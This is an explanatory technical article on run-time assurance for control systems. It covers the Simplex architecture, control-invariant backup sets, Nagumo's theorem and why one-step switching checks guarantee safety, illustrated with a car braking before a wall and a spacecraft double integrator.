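# Control-invariant backup sets and why one-step switching checks give unbounded safety

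## Why a controller's safety is hard to guarantee over long horizons

A controller is a device or program that measures a physical system at regular intervals and chooses what the system does next. Examples include cruise control, an autopilot, and the software that runs a chemical reactor. Where a wrong action can kill someone or wreck a plant, engineers want proof that the controller will never take one. They can often prove this for simple controllers, but usually not for the ones they would most like to use, including neural networks. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) still describes complete verification of realistic systems with learned components as out of reach.

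Run-time assurance is a way to keep a system safe without proving that its controller is safe. Engineers leave the untrusted controller unchanged and supervise it while it runs. In the best-known version, a supervisor checks each action before the system carries it out and allows it only if a simpler, trusted rule could still take over afterwards. Under the right assumptions, checking one action at a time keeps the system safe for as long as it runs.

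### A car approaching a wall

The *state* of a system, written x, is a list of numbers that captures everything about its present condition that bears on its next one. An *action*, u, is what the controller chooses, within the limits of the motors and brakes. A *disturbance*, w, is an influence on the next state that the controller does not choose, such as wind or varying friction. A *policy* is a rule that picks an action for each state. The *dynamics* are a function f that turns these ingredients into the next state:

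x' = f(x, u, w)

The prime here marks the state at the next check, not a derivative. Finally, the *constraint set* contains the states that violate no safety requirement at this moment, whatever may happen next. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of two aircraft in formation that must stay at least 30 meters apart. Every state that meets this requirement is in the constraint set, even if the aircraft are approaching each other fast.

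A simpler example will do for most purposes. A car drives straight at a wall at 20 m/s (72 km/h). It can brake at up to 5 m/s², and a computer checks on it every 0.1 s. Two numbers make up the state, the distance d to the wall and the speed v. As long as the car keeps moving, one period of 0.1 s changes them as follows:

v' = v + 0.1(u + w)

d' = d − 0.1v − 0.005(u + w)

The action u ranges from −5 m/s², which is full braking, to the engine's maximum acceleration. The disturbance w is an unknown acceleration from a slope or the wind, at most 0.2 m/s² in either direction. The constraint set is d ≥ 0, so a car that stops exactly at the wall counts as safe.

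If we ignore the disturbance for now, full braking from speed v takes v/5 seconds and covers v²/10 meters, or 4 seconds and 40 meters at 20 m/s. A car moving at 20 m/s and 39 meters from the wall has hit nothing, so its state lies in the constraint set, but no action can prevent a collision. Even under full braking, it reaches the wall about 3.4 seconds later at a little over 3 m/s. A monitor that tested only whether d ≥ 0 would detect no violation at the next 33 checks.

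The constraint set therefore cannot also serve as the warning signal, because the margin a car needs depends on its speed and brakes, and the condition d ≥ 0 includes neither. Any useful test has to account for the future in some way, and the difficulty is deciding how much of it to consider.

### Why predicting further ahead fails

Simulating the car for as long as it must stay safe doesn't work over long horizons, because small errors grow quickly. Suppose an unknown push accelerates the car by a steady 0.2 m/s², and the simulation receives no new measurements. After t seconds, the predicted position is wrong by half of 0.2 times t squared. At the next check, 0.1 s away, the error is one millimeter. Over the 4 seconds of an emergency stop it grows to 1.6 meters, which is small enough to handle by allowing a slightly longer braking distance. After a minute the error is 360 meters, and after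 an hour it is about 1,300 kilometers, which makes the prediction useless.

The same arithmetic applies to inertial guidance, which works out a vehicle's position by adding up measured accelerations. USAFA ECE's *Inertial Error Integration*, a teaching demonstration from the US Air Force Academy, shows that a constant accelerometer error of 0.02 m/s², a tenth of the push on the car, puts the computed position off by 3,600 meters after ten minutes.

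A real car keeps measuring its distance and correcting its errors, and this feedback stops it from straying anything like 1,300 kilometers from where the controller wants it. But a prediction made now cannot use measurements that haven't been taken yet. It would have to model how the controller will react to them, and nobody can guarantee how the controller will behave.

Allowing for everything the controller might do doesn't help either. Even if the controller could only choose between full braking and full throttle, 4 seconds would contain 40 decisions and about a trillion possible sequences, and a minute would contain more than 10^180. Worst-case methods can bound all of these together without listing them, but the sequences include holding the throttle open until the car hits the wall. Over a long enough horizon, these methods therefore classify every starting state as unsafe, including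 a car parked a kilometer away.

A controller that is only very likely to be safe at each decision also becomes less likely to stay safe as the horizon grows. If each decision has an independent one-in-a-million chance of a fatal error, a controller making ten decisions a second makes 864,000 a day, and the chance of at least one fatal error in that day is about 58 percent. Testing cannot easily show that a controller does much better. As Hobbs and colleagues explain, commercial aviation reserves "extremely improbable" for events with a probability of about one in a billion per flight hour, and a single aircraft would need some 114,000 years to fly a billion hours.

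### The Simplex architecture

Engineers usually address this problem by not relying on the high-performance controller for safety. The *Simplex architecture* (unrelated to the simplex method of linear programming) splits the job among three components.

The *advanced controller* proposes actions to achieve good performance. It doesn't have to be trusted with safety, so it can be a neural network, a program with bugs, or a person.

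The *backup policy* is the trusted rule that takes over when the system rejects a proposed action. For the car, it is full braking. The policy may be slow or wasteful, but it must keep the system inside the constraint set from any state in which it takes over.

The *decision module* sits between the advanced controller and the backup policy, and either accepts a proposed action or hands control to the backup policy. It has to reject every action that would lead to a state from which the backup policy cannot keep the system safe. It can also return control to the advanced controller once the system is safe and stable again, as in *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025).

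With disturbances again left out, the car is traveling at 20 m/s, 43 meters from the wall, and needs 40 meters to stop. The advanced controller proposes holding that speed. After 0.1 s the car would be 41 meters from the wall, so the module accepts. At the next check the advanced controller proposes the same thing, but this would leave the car 39 meters away, too close to stop. The module rejects the command and applies the brakes while the car is still 41 meters away and can stop with a meter to spare. In *Architecture Reference Models for Early Safety Analysis*, a dissertation supervised by the architecture's originator, Lui Sha, Crenshaw (2008) gives the general criterion that choosing the complex controller's command now must not prevent the simple controller from ensuring safety later.

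In May 2016, a student pilot flying an F-16 over Arizona lost consciousness in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity, and the aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System then rolled the wings level and pulled up, and the aircraft recovered less than 3,000 feet above the ground. Hobbs and colleagues class the system as a Simplex design, with the pilot as the advanced controller and a single fixed maneuver as the backup policy. The decision module predicts the maneuver's path and triggers the maneuver when that path, with a buffer added, would meet the terrain.

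The division of labor reduces the amount of software that needs a proof, and an engineer can replace the advanced controller without repeating the proof. However, *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) points out that the guarantee holds only if the backup policy and the decision module both execute correctly in every control cycle. A crash in the underlying operating system can remove the protection, because the original design guards only against faults in the advanced controller. Crenshaw adds that the sensors must work too. An early Simplex prototype balanced a pendulum on a moving cart, and it could not have kept the pendulum up if the angle sensor had failed.

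Engineers disagree about how much they must prove about the backup policy in advance. The traditional approach is to certify it before the system runs. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, prove that checks during operation can replace this certification. If the backup policy fails to produce a safe plan, the system falls back on the last plan that passed. They demonstrated the method on groups of simulated F-16s, which avoided collisions even though the neural networks controlling them occasionally issued unsafe commands. Without advance certification, the decision module has to verify whole plans while the system runs.

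### From factory upgrades to a simple core

Simplex began as a way to change software without shutting anything down. Sha and his colleagues developed it in the 1990s at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, at first for feedback control and radar systems. *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems* (Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi, 1995) describes a factory whose researchers had found a better production process and tested it successfully in a pilot plant. The line manager would not install it because the technician who had written the control code was gone, and the last attempt to modify that code had stopped production and cost thousands of dollars.

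The standard protection against computer failure was no help to such a factory. It consisted of running copies of the same program on several computers and following the majority of the outputs. Sha and colleagues identified an "upgrade paradox" in this. If engineers upgrade a minority of the copies, the others outvote them and the improvement has no effect. If they upgrade the majority and the new version has a bug, the system fails. (Copies also share their design errors, so voting never protected against those in the first place.)

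They responded by no longer requiring the components to agree. Two components are *analytically redundant* if both satisfy the stated requirements, even when their outputs differ, much as an oxygen mask and a pressurized cabin both keep a passenger alive. A new controller may then produce any output, provided the physical system stays within its safety requirements, and a trusted safety controller is ready to take over if it does not. To demonstrate this, the group invited audiences to rewrite the control software of a balanced pendulum while it was running, and to add any bugs they liked. The bugs could not make the pendulum's control worse than it had been.

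*The simplex architecture for safe on-line control system upgrades* (Seto, Krogh and colleagues, 1998) then applied the method to an industrial process, plasma-enhanced chemical vapor deposition, a standard step in semiconductor manufacturing that lays thin films on a wafer. The process had a working controller and a steady supply of ideas for better ones, which is the situation the architecture was designed for.

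In 2001 Sha turned the engineering practice into a general argument about reliability. Sha doubted many engineers' belief that several independently written programs are safer than one, because writing them takes more effort and every budget is finite. Foo's slides *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*, on Sha's article of the same name, give the underlying model, in which a program's reliability falls with its logical complexity C and rises with the effort E spent on it. Reliability over a period t is e^(−kCt/E), where k is a constant.

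With k, C and t set to 1 and 10 units of effort available, a single program that receives all the effort is about 90 percent reliable. Three programs that receive a third each are about 74 percent reliable, and a majority vote among them reaches only 83 percent, even on the generous assumption that their faults are independent. In this model, voting is more reliable only when the total effort would make a single program more than about 96 percent reliable. The exact figures depend on the exponential form, which Sha chose for its simplicity, but the trade-off between dividing and concentrating effort does not.

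Sha concluded that a system most needs a simple, reliable core that can guarantee its critical requirements. For example, suppose a programmer can verify bubble sort but not the faster quicksort. The programmer can run quicksort first and pass its output through bubble sort. Bubble sort fixes the order if quicksort got it wrong, and otherwise has almost nothing to do, so the sort stays fast. The Boeing 777 similarly backs up a sophisticated new flight controller with a second one based on the older 747's.

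The sorting example is easier than the car because a wrongly ordered list can always be corrected afterwards. Once a car has used up its braking distance, it cannot get it back, so the simple core has to step in while there is still enough room to stop.

Hobbs and colleagues nonetheless claim that a properly verified supervisor of this kind keeps the entire system safe for all time, regardless of the controller it supervises. In the car's case, it is not obvious how a test of one decision can support a claim about all of them. Each check covers one proposed action and 0.1 s of motion, followed at most by the few seconds a stop would take. The decision module does not predict where the car will be in an hour or what the advanced controller will propose at any later check.

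## Sets a system can stay inside forever

An emergency stop matters because of the state it ends in. A car that has stopped short of the wall and keeps its brakes on will never hit it, and we can know this without simulating the car's future. The car has reached a set of states that it never needs to leave, which control theorists call an *invariant* set.

### Definitions for a system checked at intervals

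Let S be a set of states, U the set of actions that the hardware can carry out, and W the set of disturbances that can occur. Without disturbances, S is *forward invariant* under a policy π if one step of the policy leads from every state in S back into S:

for every x in S, f(x, π(x)) is in S

Forward invariance depends on both the set and the policy. The states in which the car is stopped in front of the wall are forward invariant under full braking, but not under full throttle.

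S is *control invariant* if the hardware permits some policy that keeps the system inside. Every state in S then has at least one action that leads back into S, though different states may need different actions:

for every x in S there is a u in U such that f(x, u) is in S

With disturbances, the action has to work whatever the disturbance turns out to be. S is *robustly control invariant* if

for every x in S there is a u in U such that, for every w in W, f(x, u, w) is in S

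If a single policy π supplies a suitable u at every state in S, then S is *robustly forward invariant* under π. Each formula covers only one step, but that step ends in S, so the formula applies again.

The order of the phrases in the last formula matters. Take a system with one number as its state and dynamics x' = x + u + w, where u and w can each be anything from −1 to 1. If the controller could measure w before acting, it could choose u = −w and hold the state at 0 forever. If it has to act first, the possible next states fill an interval of length 2 whatever u it picks, so neither the single point 0 nor any interval shorter than 2 is robustly control invariant. The interval from −1 to 1 is robustly control invariant, because choosing u = −x gives x' = w, which is always between −1 and 1.

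Trodden, Maestre and Ishii (2025), in *On the Limits of Robust Control Under Adversarial Disturbances*, write that the standard assumption in robust control is that the controller acts first, knowing the current state but not the current disturbance. Kaynama, Mitchell and colleagues (2013), in *Scalable Safety-Preserving Robust Control Synthesis for Continuous-Time Linear Systems*, explain that whichever input comes second in the formula can depend on the first, so a cautious designer puts the disturbance second. The reverse order is valid only if the controller can observe the disturbance before it acts.

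### Safety now, stability and safety for a while

The constraint set is usually not control invariant, because it includes states from which a violation is unavoidable, such as that of the car 39 meters from the wall. An invariant set is not necessarily safe either. The set of all possible states is invariant, and so is the set of states in which the car is wrecked, because a wrecked car stays wrecked. A backup set must therefore lie inside the constraint set and be forward invariant under the backup policy.

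A controller can work as designed throughout a region and still let the system leave it. *Certifiable Explicit Model Predictive Control for Spacecraft Rendezvous under Bounded Disturbances* (2026) studies a controller that reduces to a simple linear rule in one part of the state space. A spacecraft in that region can be outside it one step later, so the paper computes a smaller, robustly invariant set within it.

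Stability is a stronger property than invariance. An equilibrium is a state that the system does not leave on its own, and its *region of attraction* is the set of states from which the system converges to it. This region is always invariant, because every state along a converging path also converges. But an invariant set need not be stable. A frictionless pendulum balanced exactly upright stays there forever, so that single state is an invariant set, but the slightest tilt makes the pendulum fall.

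Staying safe for a fixed time is weaker than invariance. Trodden and colleagues work with the set of states from which some choice of actions can keep the system inside the constraints for at least k steps, whatever the disturbance. This set can only shrink as k grows. For example, if there are no disturbances, a car that needs 160 meters to stop from 40 m/s but has one centimeter less than that can't stop in time, yet it will pass any test that covers less than the next 7.9 seconds.

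In *Real-Time Control for Autonomous Racing Based on Viability Theory*, Liniger and Lygeros (2017) raced miniature cars with a planner that chose the path that made the most progress while staying on the track for the length of the plan. The chosen path often left the car in a state from which no later plan could keep it on the track. They fixed this by allowing only plans that stay within a control-invariant set.

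### Nagumo's boundary condition

Cars and spacecraft move continuously, even if a computer checks them at intervals. With a fixed policy and no disturbance, the motion follows a differential equation dx/dt = F(x), where F(x) is the velocity of the state. A set of states S is forward invariant if every solution that starts in S stays in S for all later times.

A set S is control invariant if, for every starting state in S, some admissible control signal keeps the solution in S. Blanchini and Miani (2015), in *Set-Theoretic Methods in Control*, define a robust version that requires one control law to keep the solution in S for every starting state in S and every disturbance signal with values in W. They also require the equation to have a solution for all time. For dx/dt = u and the set x ≥ 0, the law u = 1 + x² always pushes x away from the boundary, but it fails this last requirement because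 x reaches infinity in less than 1.6 seconds.

In continuous time, it is less clear whether the controller or the disturbance chooses first, because a controller that measures the state continuously sees the effect of a disturbance at once. *A Forward Reachability Perspective on Control Barrier Functions and Discount Factors* (Choi, Lee and colleagues, 2023) makes the cautious assumption that the disturbance can react to the current control input. Such a disturbance may be able to push a state on the boundary of a closed set slightly outside it. The paper's definition therefore requires only that, for any margin, however small, and any finite time, some control signal keeps the state within that margin of S up to that time.

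Checking invariance from these definitions would mean solving the equation for every starting state. In 1942 the mathematician Mitio Nagumo found a test that uses only the velocities on the boundary. Suppose S is the set where h(x) ≥ 0, for a function h with continuous derivatives, and its boundary is where h(x) = 0. The test needs two regularity assumptions: the gradient ∇h must not be zero anywhere on the boundary, and F must be *locally Lipschitz*, which means that near any state, a small change of state changes the velocity at most in proportion. The second assumption guarantees that only one solution starts from each state. S is then forward invariant if and only if

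∇h(x) · F(x) ≥ 0 for every x with h(x) = 0

The gradient of h is perpendicular to the boundary and points into S. Its dot product with the velocity is the rate at which h changes as the system moves, so the condition holds when the velocity at every boundary point is directed into S or along the boundary. Interior states need no test because a continuous path cannot leave S without crossing the boundary.

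Both assumptions are necessary. Suppose the state is a single number x with dx/dt = 1, and S is the set x ≤ 0, which the system leaves. With h = −x, the product at the boundary is −1, so S correctly fails the test. But h = −x³ describes the same set, and its gradient at 0 is zero, so the product is zero and S wrongly passes.

Blanchini and Miani show what goes wrong when solutions are not unique. Under dx/dt = √x, the velocity at x = 0 is zero, so one solution stays there forever. Other solutions stay at 0 for any length of time and then leave, growing as t²/4, where t is the time since departure.

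Sets with corners need a more general form of the theorem, which replaces the gradient with the *tangent cone*, the set of directions in which a point can move without immediately leaving S. In *Characterizing Positively Invariant Sets*, Ghorbal and Sogokon (2021) warn that applying the theorem to such sets takes great care. They developed an algorithm that decides whether a set is invariant when polynomials define both the set and the velocities. Ghorbal's slides (2021) include a droplet-shaped set that looks invariant when plotted. The algorithm proved in 0.3 seconds that it is not, while an older method had produced no answer after four hours.

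When the controller can choose among actions, the boundary condition has the same form as the definition of robust control invariance. For every x on the boundary, there must be a u such that ∇h(x) · F(x, u, w) ≥ 0 for every w. Choi and colleagues prove this for smooth sets, under their definition with the small margin. Blanchini and Miani add that, for a working controller, the choices of u at each point must also combine into a control law under which the equation has a solution.

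Checking only the boundary is generally not enough for a system that moves in steps, because the system can jump over it. Under x' = 2 − 2x², both ends of the interval from −1 to 1 land on 0, which is inside the interval, but the midpoint lands on 2, which is outside. In discrete time, the designer therefore usually has to check every state in the set. An exception is a linear system with a convex set around the origin, where checking the boundary is enough because every interior state is a scaled-down boundary state.

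### A certificate for a moving spacecraft

Hobbs and colleagues give an example that can be worked through by hand. A spacecraft moves along a line, with position x₁ and velocity x₂, and its thrusters set the acceleration u, which is limited to between −1 and 1:

dx₁/dt = x₂

dx₂/dt = u

Engineers call this system a double integrator. Its constraint set, the box in which x₁ and x₂ both lie between −1 and 1, is not control invariant. Starting from x₁ = 0.9 and x₂ = 0.9, the spacecraft travels another 0.405 before it stops, even under full reverse thrust, so x₁ exceeds 1.

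The proposed policy is u = −x₁ − x₂. It acts like a spring that pulls the spacecraft toward the origin, together with a damper that opposes its motion. The candidate for an invariant set is the region where V ≤ 1, with

V = 1.2x₁² + 0.2x₁x₂ + 1.1x₂²

This region is a slightly tilted ellipse. V is like the energy of a pendulum with friction. If V always decreases, the system cannot leave the region. Such a function is called a *Lyapunov function*.

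Leaving the thruster limit aside for the moment, the chain rule gives the rate of change of V along the motion:

dV/dt = (2.4x₁ + 0.2x₂)x₂ + (0.2x₁ + 2.2x₂)(−x₁ − x₂)

The terms in x₁x₂ have coefficients 2.4, −0.2 and −2.2, which cancel, and what remains is

dV/dt = −0.2x₁² − 2x₂²

This is negative everywhere except at the origin. With h = 1 − V, both regularity assumptions of Nagumo's theorem hold, because the gradient of V is zero only at the origin, which is not on the boundary, and the velocity is a linear function of the state. Since h is increasing at every boundary point, the region V ≤ 1 is forward invariant.

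It remains to show that the ellipse fits inside the box. Completing the square gives

V = 1.1(x₂ + x₁/11)² + 1.191x₁²

The first term is never negative, so V ≤ 1 implies 1.191x₁² ≤ 1, and x₁ stays within ±0.916. Completing the square in x₁ instead limits x₂ to ±0.957. Every state in the ellipse therefore satisfies the constraints.

On parts of the ellipse, the policy commands an acceleration of up to 1.27, but the thrusters can deliver at most 1. If the controller clips these commands to ±1, V falls more slowly on the affected parts of the boundary, but still at a rate of at least 0.18, so the set remains invariant.

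If the computer updates u only every 0.1 s, we need the discrete-time test instead. If we again ignore the thruster limit, V decreases between consecutive checks by 0.0209x₁² − 0.0061x₁x₂ + 0.1811x₂², which is positive for every state except the origin.

The certificate leaves out some safe states. A spacecraft at rest at x₁ = 0.95 could stay there forever with its thrusters off, but V is about 1.08 there, so the state lies outside the ellipse. The ellipse is not the largest invariant set inside the box.

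### Testing candidates for a backup set

Engineers often start from a situation they already know is safe instead of searching for a function like V. Hobbs and colleagues give as examples vehicles at rest, aircraft flying in circles and spacecraft on safe orbits. Whether these situations meet the definition depends on the policy and on what the state includes.

A parked car passes if its brakes are on. The friction in the brakes adjusts to whatever force acts on the car, up to the limit of 5 m/s², so a push of 0.2 m/s² does not move it. In effect, the brakes choose their force after the disturbance has chosen its own, which is the favorable order of choices. Blanchini and Miani analyze an equation that fits this case, with x as the speed: dx/dt = −1 + w when x is positive and 1 + w when it is negative, where w is at most ½ in either direction. The speed reaches zero in finite time and stays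 there. (Nagumo's theorem does not cover this case because the velocity jumps at x = 0.)

The same car in neutral fails, because on a slope that accelerates it at 0.2 m/s², it rolls 40 meters in 20 seconds. A car parked on a railway crossing also fails if the state includes the position of an approaching train.

A fixed-wing aircraft cannot stop in the air, but it can circle at a height that clears the terrain. In still air, a constant bank angle keeps it on the circle. In a steady wind of 5 m/s, the circle drifts 3 kilometers in ten minutes at the same bank angle, so the backup policy has to steer by position over the ground. If the state includes fuel and the constraints forbid running out, the circling states do not form an invariant set, and the aircraft needs a backup set on a runway.

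For spacecraft, Hobbs and colleagues use the standard equations for a chaser moving near a target in circular orbit. Let x₁ be the distance from the target in the direction away from the planet, x₂ the distance along the orbit, and n the orbit's angular speed. If the chaser's velocity is (n/2)x₂ away from the planet and −2nx₁ along the orbit, it follows an ellipse around the target with its thrusters off. The quantity x₁² + x₂²/4 then stays constant, and its square root is the chaser's closest distance to the target. The backup set contains every such ellipse whose closest distance is at least the required minimum. Since the motion uses no fuel, the set stays invariant even when the state includes the fuel level.

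A hovering drone drains its battery, so it can't hover forever. If its state includes only position and velocity, the model leaves this out, and hovering in place looks as invariant as parking. If the state also includes battery charge, which must stay above zero in flight, every hovering state leads to one with less charge. With 20 minutes of battery left, the drone can stay safe in the air for only 20 minutes. Its backup set has to be something like standing on a landing pad with the rotors off. The drone can still hover before landing, provided that it starts down while it has enough charge to land.

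### Sets without volume

Several of these sets have no volume. "At rest" means a speed of exactly zero, and a safe orbit requires exactly the right velocity at each position, so an arbitrarily small push can take the system out of the set. In the equations for the chaser spacecraft, a velocity error of one millimeter per second along the orbit makes the whole ellipse drift by an average of three millimeters per second, or about 260 meters a day. If it drifts the wrong way, the chaser eventually comes too close to the target.

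A policy that slows the system down does not necessarily solve the problem. Hobbs and colleagues consider a vehicle that slows down by itself, with acceleration −dx/dt + u and the constraint x ≥ 0. All states at rest with x ≥ 0 form a backup set under u = 0. After a brief push, the vehicle comes to rest again in a different place, because the damping reduces its speed but does not restore its position. A steady push of 0.01 toward the boundary, however, produces a steady speed of nearly 0.01, and a vehicle that starts at x = 1 crosses the boundary after about 101 seconds.

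A large volume alone does not make an invariant set robust to disturbances either. *Nagumo's Theorem for Dubovitskij-Miljutin Tangent Cones* (Livesay, 2025) gives the example of a disk on which every state circles the center at a constant distance. The disk is invariant, but the velocity at its edge runs along the boundary, so any constant push, however weak, drives some states out. If the velocity instead points toward the center, with dx/dt = −x on a disk of radius 1, states at the edge move inward at speed 1, and the disk withstands pushes of up to 0.5 in any direction.

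A robust backup set therefore needs a policy that draws nearby states back, and enough room for disturbances that the policy has not yet corrected. Suppose that at every step a policy removes a tenth of the error and a disturbance w shifts the state by at most 0.1 in either direction, so that x' = 0.9x + w. The interval from −1 to 1 is robustly invariant, since 0.9 + 0.1 = 1, but the point 0 alone is not. Without the correction, x' = x + w eventually leaves every bounded interval under a constant push. *The Maximal Robust Positively Invariant Set for Linear Difference Inclusions* (2026) proves more generally that a linear system has a bounded, robustly invariant set if its errors die away exponentially and its disturbances are bounded.

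Under the backup policy, V falls at every point on the boundary of the ellipse V ≤ 1, even with the thrusters limited to ±1 and an unknown acceleration of up to 0.2 in either direction. The policy can therefore take over anywhere in the ellipse and keep the spacecraft inside, without having to bring it to exact rest.

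## The induction argument and its premises

A module that checks one step ahead can protect a system indefinitely because each check ensures the condition that the next check relies on. If the backup policy can take over now, and the module accepts only actions after which the backup could still take over, then the backup will be able to take over at every later check.

### The theorem and its proof

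Let C be the constraint set, W the set of disturbances that can occur, and π the backup policy. The theorem needs a set of states R with two properties:

R lies inside C

for every x in R and every w in W, f(x, π(x), w) is in R

The second property is robust forward invariance under the backup policy. R is usually the *recoverable region*, the set of states from which the backup policy reaches a backup set without leaving the constraint set. This region is invariant because, after one step, the system is either still on a path to the backup set that satisfies the constraints or already in the backup set, where it stays.

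At each check, the decision module measures the state x, receives a proposed action u and applies the *one-step check*:

accept u if f(x, u, w) is in R for every w in W; otherwise apply π(x)

The theorem then implies that a system starting in R stays in R forever, whatever the advanced controller proposes, and so never violates a constraint.

The proof is by induction on the number of checks. The system is in R at the first check by assumption. Suppose it is in R at some check. If the module accepts the proposed action, the next state is in R, because the module has just tested for this. If the module rejects the action, the backup policy acts instead, and the next state is in R because R is invariant under that policy. The system is therefore in R at every check. Since R lies inside C, none of these states violates a constraint.

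The argument holds for every possible u, so it applies even if the advanced controller is faulty, hostile or replaced while the system is running. The module only has to predict one step ahead from a fresh measurement, because the invariance of R means the backup controller can keep the system in R at every later step.

*The Safety Filter* (Hsu, Hu and Fisac, 2023) proves a more general version. Its supervisor may adjust a rejected action instead of replacing it, as long as the adjusted action passes the check whenever the backup policy's action would. The paper adds that the system might never use its backup policy and only has to remain able to use it.

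### A car that always accelerates

Without disturbances, R contains the states in which the gap is at least the braking distance, d ≥ v²/10. The surplus d − v²/10 is the distance that would remain after an emergency stop. One period of full braking changes the speed to v − 0.5 and the distance to d − 0.1v + 0.025, which leaves the surplus exactly as it was:

(d − 0.1v + 0.025) − (v − 0.5)²/10 = d − v²/10

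R is therefore invariant under full braking. (A car moving slower than 0.5 m/s stops before the period ends, with the same surplus, and then stays where it is.)

Suppose the car is traveling at 20 m/s and the advanced controller proposes to accelerate at 2 m/s². The car would cover 2.01 meters while reaching 20.2 m/s and then need 40.80 meters to stop, so the module accepts only if the gap is at least 42.81 meters. It would let the car hold its speed with a gap of 42 meters. If the module checked only the next position, it would accept the acceleration with a gap of 2.01 meters, and the car would reach the wall at 20.2 m/s.

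Suppose the car starts at 20 m/s, 50 meters from the wall, and a faulty controller proposes the same acceleration at every check. The module accepts three times, which brings the car to 20.6 m/s with 43.91 meters left. A fourth acceleration would leave it 41.84 meters from the wall when it needs 43.26 to stop, so the module brakes. At that point the car has 1.47 meters more than it needs to stop. Braking preserves this surplus, and accelerating uses up less of it at lower speeds, so at 10.1 m/s the module accepts one more proposal before braking again. The car comes to rest after 4.6 seconds, less than 5 centimeters from the wall. The module then allows three more short bursts of acceleration, each followed by braking. After 5.2 seconds the car is stopped 4 millimeters from the wall, and the module rejects every further proposal.

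### What goes wrong without each premise

The proof depends on six premises. If any of them fails, the car can crash even if the module follows its rule at every check.

The system has to start in R. The car 39 meters from the wall at 20 m/s is outside R and will hit the wall even if it brakes immediately. *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (2026) therefore limits the guarantee to systems that start inside the backup policy's control-invariant set. A vehicle can usually meet this condition by starting at rest.

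R also has to lie inside the constraint set. If R were the set of all states, the system would always stay in R, but the module would accept every action, including those that lead to a crash.

Even when R lies inside the constraint set, the theorem guarantees safety only at the moments of the checks. A drone flying at 20 m/s covers 2 meters between checks, so it could be one meter in front of a thin fence at one check and one meter behind it at the next, possibly with both states in R. Yang, Islam and colleagues, in *A Simplex Architecture for Hybrid Systems using Barrier Certificates*, therefore accept an action only if no state the system could pass through during the coming period is unsafe and every state it could be in at the end of the period is recoverable. Nigam and Talcott (2023), in *Automating Recoverability Proofs for Cyber-Physical Systems with Runtime Assurance Architectures*,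 require a proof that the interval between checks is too short for the system to enter and leave a dangerous state unnoticed.

A single inequality can also cover the whole interval, as Berrueta, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Recoverability, Not Invariance*, show. Their R is a tube around a recovery path, and it contains the states in which an energy-like function V is at most E. Let L be a bound on how fast dV/dt can change while the advanced controller is in charge. That controller may then continue for another h seconds if

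V + h·dV/dt + ½Lh² ≤ E

The left side is an upper bound on V after h seconds. As a function of h, it is an upward-opening parabola, so its maximum on any interval is at an endpoint. If it is at most E now and at most E after h seconds, it cannot exceed E in between.

The third premise is that R is invariant under the policy that takes over. Suppose the designer computes R for full braking, but the backup policy brakes at a more comfortable 4 m/s². The module intervenes 41 meters from the wall at 20 m/s, where full braking would stop the car with a meter to spare but the gentler braking needs 50 meters. The car leaves R at the third step and hits the wall at 8.5 m/s. R is still control invariant, but it is not forward invariant under the policy in use.

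The check also has to cover every next state that the disturbances allow. With an unknown push of up to 0.2 m/s², full braking may slow the car at only 4.8 m/s², so R shrinks to d ≥ v²/9.6, which means 41.67 meters at 20 m/s. A module that tests only the undisturbed next state will let a car 43.70 meters from the wall hold its speed, since it expects a gap of 41.70 meters. If the push occurs, the car is going 20.02 m/s at the next check and needs 41.75 meters. If the push then continues, the car hits the wall at 0.7 m/s. (How large a disturbance to allow for is a separate question, taken up in "What the argument requires of disturbances".)

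A rejection helps only if the switch comes in time. If the brakes respond one period late, the car that should have started braking at 41 meters starts at 39. The module has to include this delay in its prediction. With a delay of one period, it should let the car hold 20 m/s only if the gap is at least 44 meters. *SOTER* (Desai, Ghosh and colleagues, 2018) builds this allowance into a programming framework for robots. Its module runs once every Δ seconds and hands over control if any sequence of actions could take the system out of R within the next 2Δ seconds. The backup controller runs at least once every Δ seconds, so it always acts before the system can leave R. Nigam and Talcott show how a larger allowance also tolerates mistakes. A car that keeps the following distance needed for a three-period reaction time can misjudge the risk at two checks in a row, for example because of a faulty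 distance reading, before the gap falls below the minimum.

Finally, the true next state must be one of the states the model predicts. On a wet road where the brakes deliver only 3 m/s², the car needs 66.7 meters to stop from 20 m/s. The module checks every state its model predicts, but the model still uses 5 m/s², so the module starts braking at 41 meters and the car hits the wall at 12.4 m/s.

Designers can sometimes choose a model that makes unexpected observations harmless. Hsu and colleagues consider a robot that explores a building without a map. The robot treats unseen space as occupied and accepts an action only if it could then stop within space it has seen to be free. If nothing in the building moves, new observations can only add free space, so a stop that was possible before remains possible. This guarantee no longer holds if a person walks into the free space.

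None of the six premises concerns the quality of the advanced controller. Desai and colleagues treat it as a black box and need to know only the set of actions it can output. The argument still excludes a controller that can send commands to the motors without going through the module.

The premises have to hold at every check for as long as the guarantee is meant to last, and Berrueta and colleagues state this condition for their theorem. A premise with even a tiny independent chance of failing at each check is likely to fail at least once over a long run, like the unreliable controller in the first section. Most such failures would do no harm, because the car is usually far from the wall, but once a premise has failed, the theorem no longer rules out a crash.

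### Storing a verified plan

The test above requires computing R in advance. The Black-Box Simplex architecture of Mehmood and colleagues avoids this by having the decision module store a plan it has already verified.

At each check, the advanced controller proposes an action, and a backup planner builds a list of commands that begins with it. Neither program has to be trustworthy. The module then tests whether the list is *permanently safe*, meaning that the system would satisfy every constraint, whatever disturbances occur, while it carries out the commands and then repeats the last one forever. If the list passes, it replaces the stored plan. Otherwise, the module keeps the old plan. The system then carries out the first command of the stored plan, and the module deletes that command unless it is the only one left.

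The safety theorem for this design assumes that the model is accurate, that the system starts with a permanently safe plan, and that the module accepts only permanently safe plans. Under these assumptions, the system satisfies its constraints at every step, whatever the advanced controller and the backup planner produce.

The proof is again by induction, but the property preserved between checks now belongs to the plan. At every check, the stored plan is permanently safe from the current state. A replacement plan is permanently safe because the module has just tested it. If there is no replacement, the old plan without its first command is still permanently safe, because the original test covered the plan's entire future.

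The car in the earlier example is 43 meters from the wall and moving at 20 m/s. The module tests a plan to hold that speed for one period, brake for 40 periods and then keep the brakes on, and the plan passes. At the next check, a new plan of the same kind fails, so the module sends the next command in the stored plan, which is to brake.

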